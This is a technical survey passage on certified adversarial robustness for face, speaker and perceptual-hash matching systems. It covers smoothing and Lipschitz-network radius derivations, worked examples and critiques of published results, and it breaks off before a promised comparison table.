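Recent work has mostly improved measured robustness or proved properties other than the rejection of unknown images. *HALO* (Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) trains detectors on attacked images and reports better results than earlier methods, but it provides no certificate. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) takes the median score over noisy copies and gives a bonus to inputs whose scores vary little. This method beats earlier ones by up to 40 AUC points under attack, whether the attacker raises or lowers the score.

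The median alone could support a certificate. By Cohen and colleagues' formula for shifted noise, a change of length r cannot raise the median above the Φ(r/σ) quantile of the original noisy scores, which is the 84th percentile when r = σ. The bonus would also need a bound, but Stoica and colleagues rely on experiments instead.

Two recent papers prove that a detector catches altered versions of known inputs, but neither guarantee covers a stranger, whose image has no correct class. *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025) considers a training image that an attacker has pushed into another class. It guarantees, with a chosen probability, that either the classifier abstains or the change exceeded a stated size. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) requires a detector to flag every change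 that stays within a set limit and alters the predicted class. A detector that flags everything would meet this definition, so the paper also reports false alarms.

*Verification on Out-of-Distribution Detectors Under Natural Perturbations* (Zhang et al., 2025) addresses detectors of unknown inputs with a method that needs no access to the network's layers. However, the method estimates the Lipschitz constant statistically and adds a safety factor, so the guarantee holds only if that estimate is high enough. *Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data* (2026) uses a proven constant, which lowers average AUC from 90.8% to 85.1%, but it works on tables of numbers. For small pixel changes to unknown photographs, ProoD's modest guarantees still appear to be the main reference point.

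### The combined radius for open-set identification

In open-set identification, a correct acceptance requires the right template to score highest and its score to reach the threshold. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (2025) calls these conditions identification and detection, and trains a system on both. A certificate also has to cover both.

Suppose the embedding z(x) has Lipschitz constant L, each template tᵢ has length one, and the score is the plain inner product sᵢ = z(x)·tᵢ. The system has accepted the probe as person i. The radius for the threshold is (sᵢ − τ)/L, as in one-to-one verification. A change δ reduces the lead over another person j by at most L‖tᵢ − tⱼ‖‖δ‖. The accepted identity is therefore safe up to the smaller of two radii:

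r_accept = min( (sᵢ − τ)/L , minⱼ (sᵢ − sⱼ)/(L‖tᵢ − tⱼ‖) )

A rejection holds only while every template stays below the threshold, so the highest score determines its radius:

r_reject = (τ − maxᵢ sᵢ)/L

For example, take three enrolled people and a threshold of 0.30. The templates of A and B have a cosine of 0.8 and are 0.63 apart, while C's is perpendicular to both. With L = 1, the radii are:

| Scores against A, B, C | Decision | Radius for the threshold | Radius for staying nearest | Certified radius |
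|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.50, 0.05 | A | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.34, 0.10, 0.02 | A | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| 0.22, 0.27, −0.05 | None of them | 0.03 | – | 0.03 |

B's resemblance to A limits the first probe's radius, and the threshold limits the second's. *Holistic Uncertainty Estimation For Open-Set Recognition* (2024) identifies the same two sources of doubt: a probe may be close to several enrolled people, or it may be on the border between acceptance and rejection.

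An operator may care more about wrong names than about false rejections. For the second probe, a shift of 0.04 can cause a rejection, but a wrong name requires another template to score higher than A's and reach 0.30, which takes a shift of at least 0.28.

Smoothing can certify identification and rejection together. With a fixed gallery of N people, the system has N + 1 possible answers, including "none of them". It can count votes for these answers over noisy copies of the probe, and the closed-set formula then gives a certified radius for the winning answer. These certificates also stop applying once somebody new enrols.

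### An unknown person is not an unknown kind of object

Meinke and colleagues assume that an unknown input is "semantically far away" from the known classes, so no invisible change should make it acceptable. In identity verification, however, a stranger's photograph shows a normal face, perhaps taken with the same camera as the enrolled photographs, and the stranger may closely resemble someone in the gallery.

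Among GOOD's tests, the one with letters is closest to this situation, since letters and digits are both handwritten and some look alike. The guaranteed AUC there was only 3.3%, although the detector separated unaltered letters from digits very well. Attacks reduced the AUC only to 53.8%, so the true worst case lies between 3.3% and 53.8%.

The training methods do not carry over easily either. GOOD and ProoD train a network to give low confidence to a broad collection of unknown images. This training cannot teach a face network to reject a particular stranger, because the same person may be a stranger to one phone and the owner of another. A certified discriminator could learn to separate faces from other objects, but a stranger's face would pass that test. The rejection has to come from the comparison with the templates. Its radius is small when the unaltered face scores just below the threshold,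 as in the three-person example, where the rejected probe's highest score was 0.27 and the threshold was 0.30.

*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) shows how much resemblance to known inputs matters. Its detector has a statistical certificate that limits false alarms on known inputs. One experiment moved each unknown input part of the way towards its nearest known neighbour, measured in the features that the detector uses. The detector caught 61.5% of unknown inputs when they were not moved, 21.6% when they were moved a quarter of the way, and 0.4% when they were moved three quarters. The certificate held throughout because it does not cover the detection of unknown inputs.

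## Smoothing with random noise for speakers and image matching

Korzh and colleagues used averaged embeddings to certify speaker identification. They released the work as a preprint in 2024 and published it in 2025. Their system compares a voice recording with the templates of enrolled speakers and returns the name of the speaker whose template is closest. They describe their work as the first to give provable guarantees for speaker recognition, although Chandrasekaran and colleagues had certified speaker identification in 2019. Korzh and colleagues add noise to the recording itself, so their certificates cover changes to the sound wave, which the 2019 certificates did not.

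### Turning two templates into one score

As before, g(x) is the average of the unit-length embeddings of many noisy copies of an input x, here a recording. Let c₁ be the template nearest to g(x) and c₂ the second nearest, both of length one. Korzh and colleagues combine them in a single number,

φ = ⟨g(x), c₁ − c₂⟩ / (2‖c₁ − c₂‖) + 1/2

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product. Dividing c₁ − c₂ by its length gives a unit vector that points from the second template towards the first. The inner product of this vector with any single embedding lies between −1 and 1, so halving it and adding 1/2 gives a score between 0 and 1. φ is the average of that score over the noisy copies.

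The Φ⁻¹ lemma of Salman and colleagues covers averages of exactly this kind. A change δ to the recording can lower Φ⁻¹(φ) by at most ‖δ‖₂/σ. When g(x) is equally far from both templates, φ is 1/2 and Φ⁻¹(φ) is zero, so the second template cannot overtake the first as long as the change is shorter than

R = σΦ⁻¹(φ)

For example, suppose the two templates are perpendicular and g(x) has inner products of 0.50 and 0.05 with them. Then φ is 0.45/2.83 + 0.5, or 0.659, and Φ⁻¹(φ) is 0.41. With σ = 0.01, the radius is 0.0041.

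This radius is only slightly larger than the one from Smoothed Embeddings, the few-shot method of Pautov and colleagues. If γ is the distance from g(x) to the boundary between the two templates, then φ = 1/2 + γ/2, and the older method gives a radius of 1.25σγ. Near 1/2, Φ⁻¹ is almost a straight line with slope √(2π), so the new radius, σΦ⁻¹(1/2 + γ/2), is also about 1.25σγ. It is larger only because Φ⁻¹ becomes steeper further from 1/2.

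| Distance γ to the boundary | Older radius | New radius | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.125σ | 0.126σ | 0.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.376σ | 0.385σ | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.627σ | 0.674σ | 7.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.877σ | 1.036σ | 18% |

Korzh and colleagues call the improvement marginal, and part of it may come from a mistake. They state the older radius with the squared denominator, which does not follow from its proof. If they used that formula in the comparison, they understated the older method's radius whenever the two templates were more than 1 apart, by 29% for perpendicular templates.

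Their theorem has the same gap as the older procedure because it considers only the two nearest templates. In the earlier example with three templates, the method would return a radius of 0.0067 for σ = 0.01, but the proof supports only 0.0023. A correct version has to compute φ against every rival and use the smallest value.

### Estimating the radius in a large gallery

The procedure starts like that of Pautov and colleagues, using two batches of noisy copies to compute a confidence interval for the distance to each template. It adds copies until the intervals separate the nearest template from the second nearest, and the second from the third, and it abstains if this would take more than 100,000 copies. In a new final step, it estimates φ from all the copies, subtracts an allowance for sampling error, and returns σΦ⁻¹ of the result.

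With 100,000 copies, the allowance is about 0.006. Enrolment needs no noise at all, because each template is an average of ordinary embeddings.

Korzh and colleagues give the overall failure probability as 1 − (1 − α)^(K+1), where α is the chance that any one estimate fails. For their default settings, this probability is 67%. The table also applies the formula to the smallest and largest galleries they tested.

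| Enrolled speakers | Failure probability, α = 0.001 | Failure probability, α = 0.0001 | α needed for 0.1% overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 | 11% | 1.2% | 8.4 in a million |
| 1,118 | 67% | 11% | 0.89 in a million |
| 7,323 | 99.9% | 52% | 0.14 in a million |

The formula multiplies the probabilities as if the estimates were independent, but they all come from the same noisy copies. Without independence, the safe rule is to add the probabilities of error. For 1,118 speakers, the sum is 112%, which guarantees nothing.

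So α has to be roughly inversely proportional to the size of the gallery. This reduces the radius only slightly, because the allowance for sampling error grows with the square root of the logarithm of 1/α. For 1,118 speakers and an overall failure probability of 0.1%, the allowance rises from 0.006 to 0.009, which reduces the radius by less than 2% in the example with perpendicular templates.

A simpler procedure would avoid most of these problems. It would pick the likely speaker from a first batch of copies, then use a second batch to compute a lower bound on φ against each of the other speakers. If every bound is above 1/2, the chosen speaker's template is the nearest, and the smallest bound gives a radius that holds against all the others. The procedure also wouldn't need to separate the second-nearest template from the third. That requirement probably causes needless abstentions, since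 two of a thousand other speakers can easily be almost equally far away.

### Three seconds of speech

Korzh and colleagues tested the method on VoxCeleb, two public collections of recordings from more than 7,000 speakers. The test recordings came from the 118 speakers in VoxCeleb2's test set. In the default setting, the gallery held 1,118 speakers, each with a template made from five recordings. Every clip lasted three seconds and contained 48,000 values, at 16,000 per second. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.01.

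They used two existing networks. ECAPA-TDNN takes a spectrogram, a chart of the sound's frequencies over time, and the network from the Pyannote toolkit takes the raw waveform.

| | ECAPA-TDNN | Pyannote |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers per embedding | 192 | 512 |
| Accuracy without smoothing | 95.0% | 88.3% |
| Equal error rate without smoothing | 0.34% | 1.17% |
| Equal error rate with smoothing | 0.89% | 1.40% |
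| Computing time | about 120 seconds | about 30 seconds |

Smoothing with even fairly weak noise made ECAPA-TDNN's equal error rate about 2.6 times as high. The computing times, apparently for one recording, are far too long for a caller waiting to get into a bank account.

The certified radii are tiny. In the preprint, Korzh and colleagues plot certified accuracy at the default noise level up to radii of about 0.0035 for Pyannote and 0.005 for ECAPA-TDNN, and they describe their results as loose. Digital audio commonly stores each value as one of 65,536 levels. If the values run from −1 to 1, shifting all 48,000 by one level produces a change of length 0.0067, which is outside the certified range. By comparison, the noise the system adds has a typical length of 2.2.

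Raising σ to 0.05 gave larger radii but lower accuracy. Certified accuracy fell as more speakers enrolled. It improved with longer recordings, up to a point. Korzh and colleagues explain that a change of a given size distorts a long recording proportionally less. Since the radius depends only on σ and φ, a longer recording can help only by raising φ, for instance because its averaged embedding lies closer to the speaker's template.

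Korzh and colleagues found that both the original and the smoothed network remained accurate under attacks well beyond the certified radii. They tried projected gradient descent, a standard attack that follows the network's gradient in small steps, with changes of length up to 1.0. They also tried random noise and a universal perturbation, a single change designed to work on many recordings, with lengths up to 10. They caution that stronger attacks exist, so the true limit may be closer to the certified radii.

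### Why counting names certifies more

In the preprint's appendix, Korzh and colleagues also applied ordinary smoothing to a fixed list of speakers. The plots for this case extend to radii of about 0.035 to 0.04, roughly ten times as far as with averaged embeddings. This is about the most that voting can certify with 100,000 copies, because the ceiling is 3.8σ, or 0.038 for σ = 0.01.

The difference comes from what the two methods measure. A vote measures how consistently the noisy copies give the same name, so it reaches its maximum when all of them are nearest to c₁, however narrow the lead in each case. φ measures how far the averaged embedding is from the boundary, and that distance has a geometric limit. Even if every noisy copy landed exactly on c₁, φ would only be 1/2 + ‖c₁ − c₂‖/4. This caps the radius at 1.05σ for perpendicular templates and 0.67σ for templates 60 degrees apart.

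In the earlier example with inner products of 0.50 and 0.05, the averaged embedding gave a radius of 0.0041. If all 100,000 noisy copies of that recording were nearest to the same template, a vote would certify a radius of 0.038.

The advantage of averaging embeddings over voting on names is that it limits how far the embedding can move. This helps if a later step needs the similarity score, for example to combine it with a score from a face camera. Korzh and colleagues defend averaging on the grounds that it does not require class probabilities, and so may suit embedding networks better. But voting does not require them either, and when someone enrols, the system can compare the same noisy embeddings with the new template and recount the votes.

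### A radius for one claimed identity

The formula for φ requires two competing templates, so Korzh and colleagues do not apply it to speaker verification. But the Φ⁻¹ lemma requires only a score between 0 and 1, so the match threshold can replace the second template. The resulting formula does not come from a published paper, but its derivation is short.

Let t be the claimed template and s = g(x)·t the averaged score. Each noisy copy has a score between −1 and 1. Adding 1 and dividing by 2 gives a number between 0 and 1, and the average of these numbers is (1 + s)/2. By the lemma, a change δ to the input moves Φ⁻¹((1 + s)/2) by at most ‖δ‖₂/σ. The decision can change only if this value reaches the one that corresponds to the threshold τ, so the certified radius is

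R = σ·|Φ⁻¹((1 + s)/2) − Φ⁻¹((1 + τ)/2)|

With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.30, a genuine speaker with an averaged score of 0.60 has a radius of 0.25 × (0.842 − 0.385), or 0.114. The simpler bound on averaged embeddings gives 0.094 for the same score. A stranger who scores 0.25 is rejected with a radius of 0.25 × (0.385 − 0.319), or 0.017.

The published formula for φ is very close to this one. If we set c₁ = t and c₂ = −t, so that c₂ is an imaginary rival pointing in the opposite direction from t, φ becomes (1 + s)/2. Its cut-off of 1/2 then corresponds to a threshold of zero on s, and verification only needs a different cut-off.

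Because the system estimates one score, the failure probability stays at α no matter how many people enrol. The number of noisy copies has more effect on the certificate, especially near the threshold. With α = 0.1% and a standard bound for averages, estimating the score from 10,000 copies reduces the genuine speaker's radius from 0.114 to 0.098 and the stranger's from 0.017 to 0.004. With 5,000 copies, the stranger gets no certificate.

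### Voting on the match decision

The alternative is to take a majority vote between "match" and "no match" over the noisy copies. If a share p of them gives the winning answer, the radius is σΦ⁻¹(p).

To compare the two methods, suppose the noisy scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.10. The vote's radius is then σ|s − τ|/0.10. The next table again uses σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.30, with no allowance for sampling error.

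| Average score | Decision | Radius from the averaged score | Radius from the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Match | 0.114 | 0.75 |
| 0.35 | Match | 0.017 | 0.125 |
| 0.25 | No match | 0.017 | 0.125 |
| 0.00 | No match | 0.096 | 0.75 |

Voting certifies about seven times as much here. Its advantage would disappear only if the noisy scores had a standard deviation of around 0.8, which is very large for scores between −1 and 1, so voting is the better choice for a plain yes-or-no check.

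A majority vote is equivalent to comparing the median noisy score with the threshold τ. This makes the threshold easier to calibrate, because an operator can measure the median scores of same-person and different-person pairs and set τ to reach a target false match rate.

### Hardened references for image matching

Sun, Kim and colleagues used such a vote in DualShield, an August 2026 defence that protects existing perceptual hashes against evasion without retraining their networks. The stated guarantee covers changes to the uploaded image but assumes that the stored reference is fixed.

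Noise alone gave uneven protection. In a test on 300 matching pairs of images per hash, DualShield added noise with σ = 0.10. For NeuralHash, it recognised the match and certified it at a radius of 0.2 for only 51% of pairs. The mean radius across eight hashes was 0.252.

The second part of the defence, called hardening, changes the reference image before the platform publishes it. An optimiser makes 200 small adjustments, each of which should raise the smoothed matcher's confidence on slightly altered copies of the image and make it less likely to match unrelated images. No colour value may change by more than 16 of its 256 levels. An attacker who downloads the published image starts from a version that is harder to push across the threshold.

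With hardening, all pairs for all eight hashes had a certified radius of at least 0.2, and the mean radius rose to 0.299. Seven of the hashes had a mean of 0.2993, the largest radius that can be certified with 5,000 samples, so the means can't be used to rank those seven by robustness. With 100,000 samples, the largest certifiable radius would be 0.38.

The next table covers the six hashes whose designers did not train them for certification. The attacks are white-box, meaning the attacker knows the network and the defence, and each makes a change of length up to 90 to the image. The crop keeps 90% of each side.

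| Hash | Certified at 0.2, noise only | Attack success, noise only | Attack success, noise and hardening | Missed after crop, no defence | Missed after crop, noise and hardening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash | 51.3% | 76.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 26.7% |
| SSCD | 69.0% | 85.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 79.3% |
| SimDINO | 69.0% | 86.7% | 32.0% | 0.7% | 22.9% |
| ViT2Hash | 86.3% | 37.0% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 12.2% |
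| DINOHash | 88.7% | 54.7% | 2.7% | 1.3% | 6.4% |
| HybridHash | 92.7% | 21.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% |

Without a defence, the attack succeeded every time against these six hashes. Hardening helped against the attack but made several hashes worse at recognising a slightly cropped image. A two-degree rotation defeated the hardened SSCD matcher in 69% of cases, compared with 1.3% for the original. Someone who wants to re-upload a banned image could make that rotation in any photo editor. Sun, Kim and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off and state that their certificate does not cover such transformations.

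The attack results also provide little evidence about the certificate, because the attacks changed the images far more than the certificate covers. The images have 512 by 512 pixels in three colours. A change of length 90 is equivalent to shifting every colour value by 26 levels, while the certified radius of 0.3 is equivalent to less than a tenth of one level. Even the smallest attacks in the study, with a length of 40, were more than 130 times as large as the certified radius.

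At length 40, attacks on the fully protected hashes succeeded in 0.09% of cases on average. At length 180, where the images are badly degraded, the average was 30.8%, and SimDINO failed 98.3% of the time. A better attack could succeed more often. Sun, Kim and colleagues describe a gradient attack and test its result with fresh noise, but they do not describe averaging its gradients over noisy copies, which Salman and colleagues did to attack smoothed classifiers.

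In a black-box test, the attacker could only submit images and read the returned scores, for up to 1,500 queries. Noise alone reduced the average attack success rate only from 20.6% to 18.0%. Adding hardening lowered it to 1.3%.

Hardening is also more visible than its description suggests. Hardened images averaged 0.70 for DINOHash and 0.63 for ViT2Hash on a common measure of structural similarity, where identical images score 1. Images altered by an attack of length 40 on the unprotected versions of these hashes scored about 0.62. Sun, Kim and colleagues note visible differences in texture for some hashes and suggest weaker hardening where appearance matters.

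The method assumes the attacker has only the hardened version. A platform that looks for known illegal images cannot ensure this, because the originals are already in circulation. Hardening also does not carry over easily to faces and voices. It works for image matching because a copy of the published image contains the added pattern, but a new photograph of a person does not contain a pattern added to the enrolment photo. A face system could adjust the stored template instead, but it would need to check that the adjusted template still rejects other people.

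### Training the hash to be certifiable

In CertPHash (2025), Yang, Liu and colleagues trained hash networks to keep the computed bounds on the hash tight, so that a certification program can prove a limit on how much the hash can change. The proof has no failure probability, and matching takes one run of the network per new image instead of thousands. However, a platform has to replace its existing hash with a specially trained one.

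Sun, Kim and colleagues included two CertPHash models, C-PDNA and C-PDQ, among their eight hashes and certified them both ways.

| | C-PDNA | C-PDQ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean radius, bounds on the network | 0.297 | 0.128 |
| Mean radius, noise only | 0.299 | 0.299 |
| Certified at 0.2, bounds on the network | 98.3% | 0% |
| Certified at 0.2, noise only | 100% | 100% |
| Unrelated pairs matched, no defence | 5.9% | 100% |

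For C-PDNA, certified training achieves almost the same radius as smoothing with 5,000 samples, and it needs no sampling. Both models trained for certification reached the smoothing ceiling without hardening, while none of the other six did, so this training seems to produce hashes that also stay stable under random noise.

CertPHash can guarantee more than these L2 radii show. Yang, Liu and colleagues trained and certified their models for changes of up to 8/255 per colour value. Changing every value in a 512 by 512 pixel image by that much gives an L2 norm of nearly 28. However, an L2 radius of 0.3 covers a change of 0.2 to a single value, which the 8/255 limit excludes, so neither guarantee includes the other.

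The false matches are harder to interpret. C-PDQ matched every unrelated pair, although Yang, Liu and colleagues had certified 95% of images against collisions in their own tests. The threshold may explain this. For all eight hashes, Sun, Kim and colleagues counted two images as a match if at most 20% of the bits differed. Distances between unrelated images vary from hash to hash, so a threshold that suits NeuralHash may be far too loose for C-PDQ.

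A loose threshold also makes evasion look harder than it is. With noise added, no attack of any tested length succeeded against either CertPHash model. This result is uninformative for C-PDQ because the matcher accepted everything. It is more informative for C-PDNA, but at that model's false match rate of 5.9%, comparing one innocent photograph with 1,000 unrelated references would produce about 59 false matches.

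## Lipschitz networks for face verification

CertPHash avoids sampling by training the network so that a program can easily bound its outputs for all images near a given one. A 1-Lipschitz network also avoids sampling, because none of its layers can increase the distance between two inputs. Two embeddings are therefore at most as far apart as the images that produced them. Researchers have used these networks to decide whether two images are similar, both for general images and for faces.

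### An image-similarity measure with a certificate

*LipSim*, a 2023 preprint published at ICLR 2024, starts from DreamSim, a measure of how alike two pictures look to people. DreamSim joins the embeddings that three large vision networks produce for each picture, then computes the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the two results. It agrees well with human judgement, but small changes to a picture can make it inaccurate. In an attack on 500 ImageNet photographs, changes of length 1.0 raised the average distance between a picture and its altered copy from 0 to about 0.6, which DreamSim also gives to visibly different pictures.

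The researchers trained a 1-Lipschitz network to reproduce DreamSim's embeddings. It has 20 convolutional and 7 linear layers, and each layer computes

φ(x) = x − 2W D⁻¹ ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

where training sets W and b, and D is a diagonal matrix computed from W so that the layer cannot enlarge a distance. With a single input, W is just a number w and D is w². The output is then x wherever ReLU returns zero, and −x plus a constant everywhere else. This folds the number line at one point, and folding a line never moves two points further apart.

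After the last layer, the network adds a constant vector to the output to increase its norm, then projects the result onto the unit ball. If the projected vector has a norm below 1, the system abstains, but this never happened on the test data. When the embeddings of the original and changed images both have norm 1, a change of norm 1.0 to the image can move its embedding by a cosine distance of at most 0.5.

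The certificate applies to a two-way choice. Each test case has a reference picture x, two variations x₀ and x₁, and a record of which variation people found more similar to the reference. Let M be the difference between the two cosine distances from the reference, and f the network with its projection. If the attacker changes only the reference, the choice stays the same up to

R = M / ‖f(x₀) − f(x₁)‖₂

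This is the nearest-template radius, with the two variations as templates. If the distances are 0.30 and 0.50 and the variations' embeddings are 0.8 apart, the radius is 0.25. The general formula for classifiers gives only 0.10, because it must hold even when the variations' embeddings point in opposite directions.

The system checks the vector's length only for the original picture, so an altered picture could have a vector shorter than 1. That does not affect a two-way choice, because shortening the vector multiplies both similarities by the same factor.

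The next table shows how often each measure agreed with people when an attacker changed the reference picture.

| Measure | Unaltered | Length 0.5 | Length 1.0 | Length 2.0 | Length 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 46.3% | 16.7% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| LipSim | 85.6% | 82.9% | 79.8% | 72.2% | 61.8% |

The certified scores are much lower. A model with the same unaltered score has a certified score of 62.9% at a radius of 0.14, 35.4% at 0.28 and 11.2% at 0.42. Training with a larger margin raised the last figure to 23.5% but lowered the unaltered score to 82.9%. The certified scores at 0.28 and 0.42 are weak, since a rule that always picked the first variation would be perfectly stable and right about half the time. The gap between the attack results and the certificates is large because the attack missed many harmful changes, the certificate is loose, or both.

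### The angle bound

Paik and colleagues presented their work at the computer-vision conference ECCV in 2024 as the first certifiable-robustness result for open-set face recognition. Their system makes a threshold decision, which *LipSim* does not certify. Their theorem requires only a 1-Lipschitz network.

The rescaling step has no global Lipschitz constant, but the certificate can use the length of the output before rescaling, which the system computes for each image. The following derivation uses only elementary geometry. It is not Paik and colleagues' proof, but it agrees with their finding that the radius is proportional to the length of the feature vector.

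Let z be the network's output before rescaling, r its length, and θ its angle to the template. The system declares a match if θ is at most the threshold angle θτ.

1. A change δ to the image moves z by at most ‖δ‖₂, because the network is 1-Lipschitz.
2. Moving a vector of length r by a distance d, where d is less than r, turns it by at most arcsin(d/r). The vector turns furthest when its new direction just touches the ball of radius d around z.
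3. The angle to the template changes by no more than the angle through which z turns. The decision therefore stays the same as long as arcsin(‖δ‖₂/r) is smaller than |θτ − θ|.

For a gap of up to 90 degrees, the certified radius is

R = r·sin|θτ − θ|

For a larger gap, the radius is r, since a change of that length could reduce the vector to zero, which has no direction. Neither formula can be improved without more information about the network, because an attacker who could move z freely would need to move it exactly this far.

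Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) write in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* that many face systems set the threshold at 70 degrees or less. With a threshold of 70 degrees, a typical stranger at 90 degrees to the template has a gap of 20 degrees. If r = 5, the radius is 5 × sin 20°, or about 1.71. If r = 0.5, the radius is about 0.17, although the similarity score is the same.

The system can also compute the radius directly from the score s = cos θ and the threshold τ = cos θτ:

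R = r·|s√(1 − τ²) − τ√(1 − s²)|

A stranger with a score of 0 has a radius of τr, while a perfect match with a score of 1 has a radius of r√(1 − τ²). At a threshold angle of 70 degrees, the radii are about 0.34r and 0.94r. For equal feature lengths, the certificate covers much larger changes to a perfect match than to a typical stranger's photograph. Raising τ would protect better against impersonation but leave less room for changes to genuine users' photographs.

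The length r provides protection only if the network's Lipschitz constant is known. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two classifiers and one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network had a logit margin of 10.2, but a change of length 0.07 removed it. With a 1-Lipschitz network, the same image had a certified radius of 0.24.

### Changes to both images

The geometry also covers an attacker who can alter both the probe and the reference photograph. Suppose their feature vectors have lengths r₁ and r₂, and the attacker changes the images by lengths a and b. Each vector can turn towards or away from the other, so the decision stays the same if

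arcsin(a/r₁) + arcsin(b/r₂) < |θτ − θ|

where a is less than r₁ and b is less than r₂. With a gap of 20 degrees and two vectors of length 5, the attacker can turn each vector by up to 10 degrees without changing the decision. That allows any change shorter than 0.87 to each image. If the reference vector has length 0.5 instead, the limit for equal changes falls to about 0.16, because a small change to the reference photograph can now use up most of the 20 degrees.

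A system that stores only the rescaled template loses the template's original length, r₂. The developer has to store that length as well for the guarantee to cover altered enrolment photographs.

Blurred or badly lit photographs tend to produce shorter feature vectors in ordinary face models. If the same is true of 1-Lipschitz networks, a poor enrolment photograph would weaken the guarantee for every later comparison that allows for changes to the reference.

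### Why the usual training gives small radii

When Paik and colleagues applied a training method for typical face recognition systems, the certified radii were very small. The angle bound suggests why. Losses such as *ArcFace* use only the direction of each feature vector, so two networks that produce vectors in the same directions have the same loss. This holds even if one network's vectors have length 5 and the other's have length 0.005, which makes the second network's radii a thousand times smaller.

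Multiplying an ordinary network's output by 1,000 also multiplies its Lipschitz constant by 1,000, so the certified radius does not change.

Angular training may even favour short vectors. Suppose a network gives photographs of two people feature vectors of length 10 that are 1 apart. The angle between them is only 5.7 degrees. To increase the angle to 90 degrees without moving the vectors further apart, the network has to remove most of what they have in common. If the vectors remain equal in length, this shortens them to 0.71.

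Paik and colleagues propose an alternative training method that achieves large radii. The angle bound implies that any such method has to preserve the length of feature vectors while separating people by angle, which ordinary angular losses do not do.

Brau and colleagues describe a similar problem in classifiers, where a 1-Lipschitz classifier trained without regard to its margin gives valid certificates with radii close to zero. One remedy is a margin-based loss like the one Tsuzuku and colleagues used. A developer could apply this to face pairs by penalising every pair that the system decides wrongly or whose r·sin|θτ − θ| is below the target.

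### A ceiling on the radius

Paik and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the achievable radius. There must be a limit because, if the system accepts one image and rejects another against the same template, their certified radii cannot add up to more than the distance between the images. Otherwise some image between them would be certified both as a match and as a non-match.

For a 1-Lipschitz network, this distance also limits the length of the feature vectors. Suppose photographs of two people are 10 apart, which in a 112 by 112 colour image is a difference of about 13 of the 256 levels in every value. If their feature vectors are perpendicular and both have length r, the vectors are r√2 apart. This distance can be at most 10, so r is at most 7.1. With a threshold of 70 degrees and the first person's vector as the template, the second person's photograph has a certified radius of at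 most 2.4.

A developer cannot get around this limit by adding a constant vector to every output, as *LipSim* does to make its vectors longer. Take two perpendicular vectors of length 1 and add the same vector of length 10, perpendicular to both:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each vector | 1 | 10.05 |
| Angle between them | 90° | 8.1° |
| Threshold at half that angle | 45° | 4.0° |
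| Certified radius | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The vectors are ten times longer, but the certified radius does not change because the angle between them is correspondingly smaller. The radius depends on the distance between the vectors of different people, which a 1-Lipschitz network cannot make larger than the distance between their photographs.

### The cost in accuracy

Limiting a network's Lipschitz constant can make it less accurate. On unaltered pictures, *LipSim* agreed with people about 11 percentage points less often than DreamSim, the measure its network imitates. Paik and colleagues describe their face system as a proof of concept, so its accuracy does not show how much a commercial product would lose.

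A phone or border gate can tolerate little of this loss because it needs a very low false match rate. An operator can lower that rate by raising the threshold, but Kim and colleagues warn that doing this with an existing face model greatly increases false rejections.

More training data may help. Brau and colleagues report that doubling the training set for 1-Lipschitz classifiers on CIFAR-10 increased certified accuracy by about 5%. Face datasets are much larger than CIFAR-10, but if the same pattern holds for faces, each further gain of this size would require doubling the training set again.

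### Other norms

The angle bound limits the L2 length of a change. An attacker might change every colour value by a small amount, and the L∞ norm measures the largest of these changes. In a 112 by 112 colour image, changing all 37,632 values by ε gives an L2 length of 194ε. An L2 radius of 1.71 therefore covers L∞ changes of about two of the 256 levels, while a radius of 0.17 covers less than a quarter of one level.

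A network designed for the L∞ norm can avoid this conversion at the input. *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021) describes one in which each neuron computes the L∞ distance between its input and its weights, instead of a weighted sum. If no input value changes by more than ε, this distance cannot change by more than ε either. The whole network is therefore 1-Lipschitz in the L∞ norm.

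For classifiers, the margin certificate needs little adjustment. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives a general version that uses the same norm to measure changes to the input and to the logits. If a classifier is 1-Lipschitz in the L∞ norm, its certified L∞ radius is half the margin.

A face system needs one more step because it compares angles, which depend on L2 lengths. If each of 512 output values moves by at most ε, the whole vector can move by up to √512·ε, or 22.6ε. The L∞ radius is therefore

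R∞ = r·sin|θτ − θ| / 22.6

This divisor is much smaller than the 194 needed to convert an L2 certificate. However, the L∞ network would not necessarily have larger radii, because its feature vectors may be shorter and its angles less accurate.

### Comparison with smoothing

The Lipschitz method requires a new face network, whereas smoothing can protect an existing one. The new network's embeddings would not match the old templates, so an operator would have to process the stored enrolment photographs again or ask everyone to re-enrol.

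The choice of architecture is also limited. Many recent face models are transformers, which use attention to combine information from different parts of an image. Brau and colleagues explain that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, because it multiplies its input by weights that depend on that input. Researchers have built Lipschitz versions of attention, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. LipNeXt, the large network by Hu and colleagues, does not use attention.

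Once the network is built, certifying a pair takes only one network run on the probe. The system then compares the resulting vector with the template and computes the radius from r, s and τ. DualShield needs 10,200 network runs for each certified pair. A search through 727,975 templates also takes only one run of the Lipschitz network, and its certificates have no failure probabilities to add up across templates.

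The speed also lets a developer measure the false match rate on millions of pairs as they would for an ordinary face system, without a separate vote for each pair.

The relative size of the radii depends on the length of the feature vectors. The next table uses a threshold of 0.30 and compares the angle bound with the earlier majority-voting example, where σ = 0.25 and the noisy scores had a standard deviation of 0.10. The voting figures are again not adjusted for sampling error.

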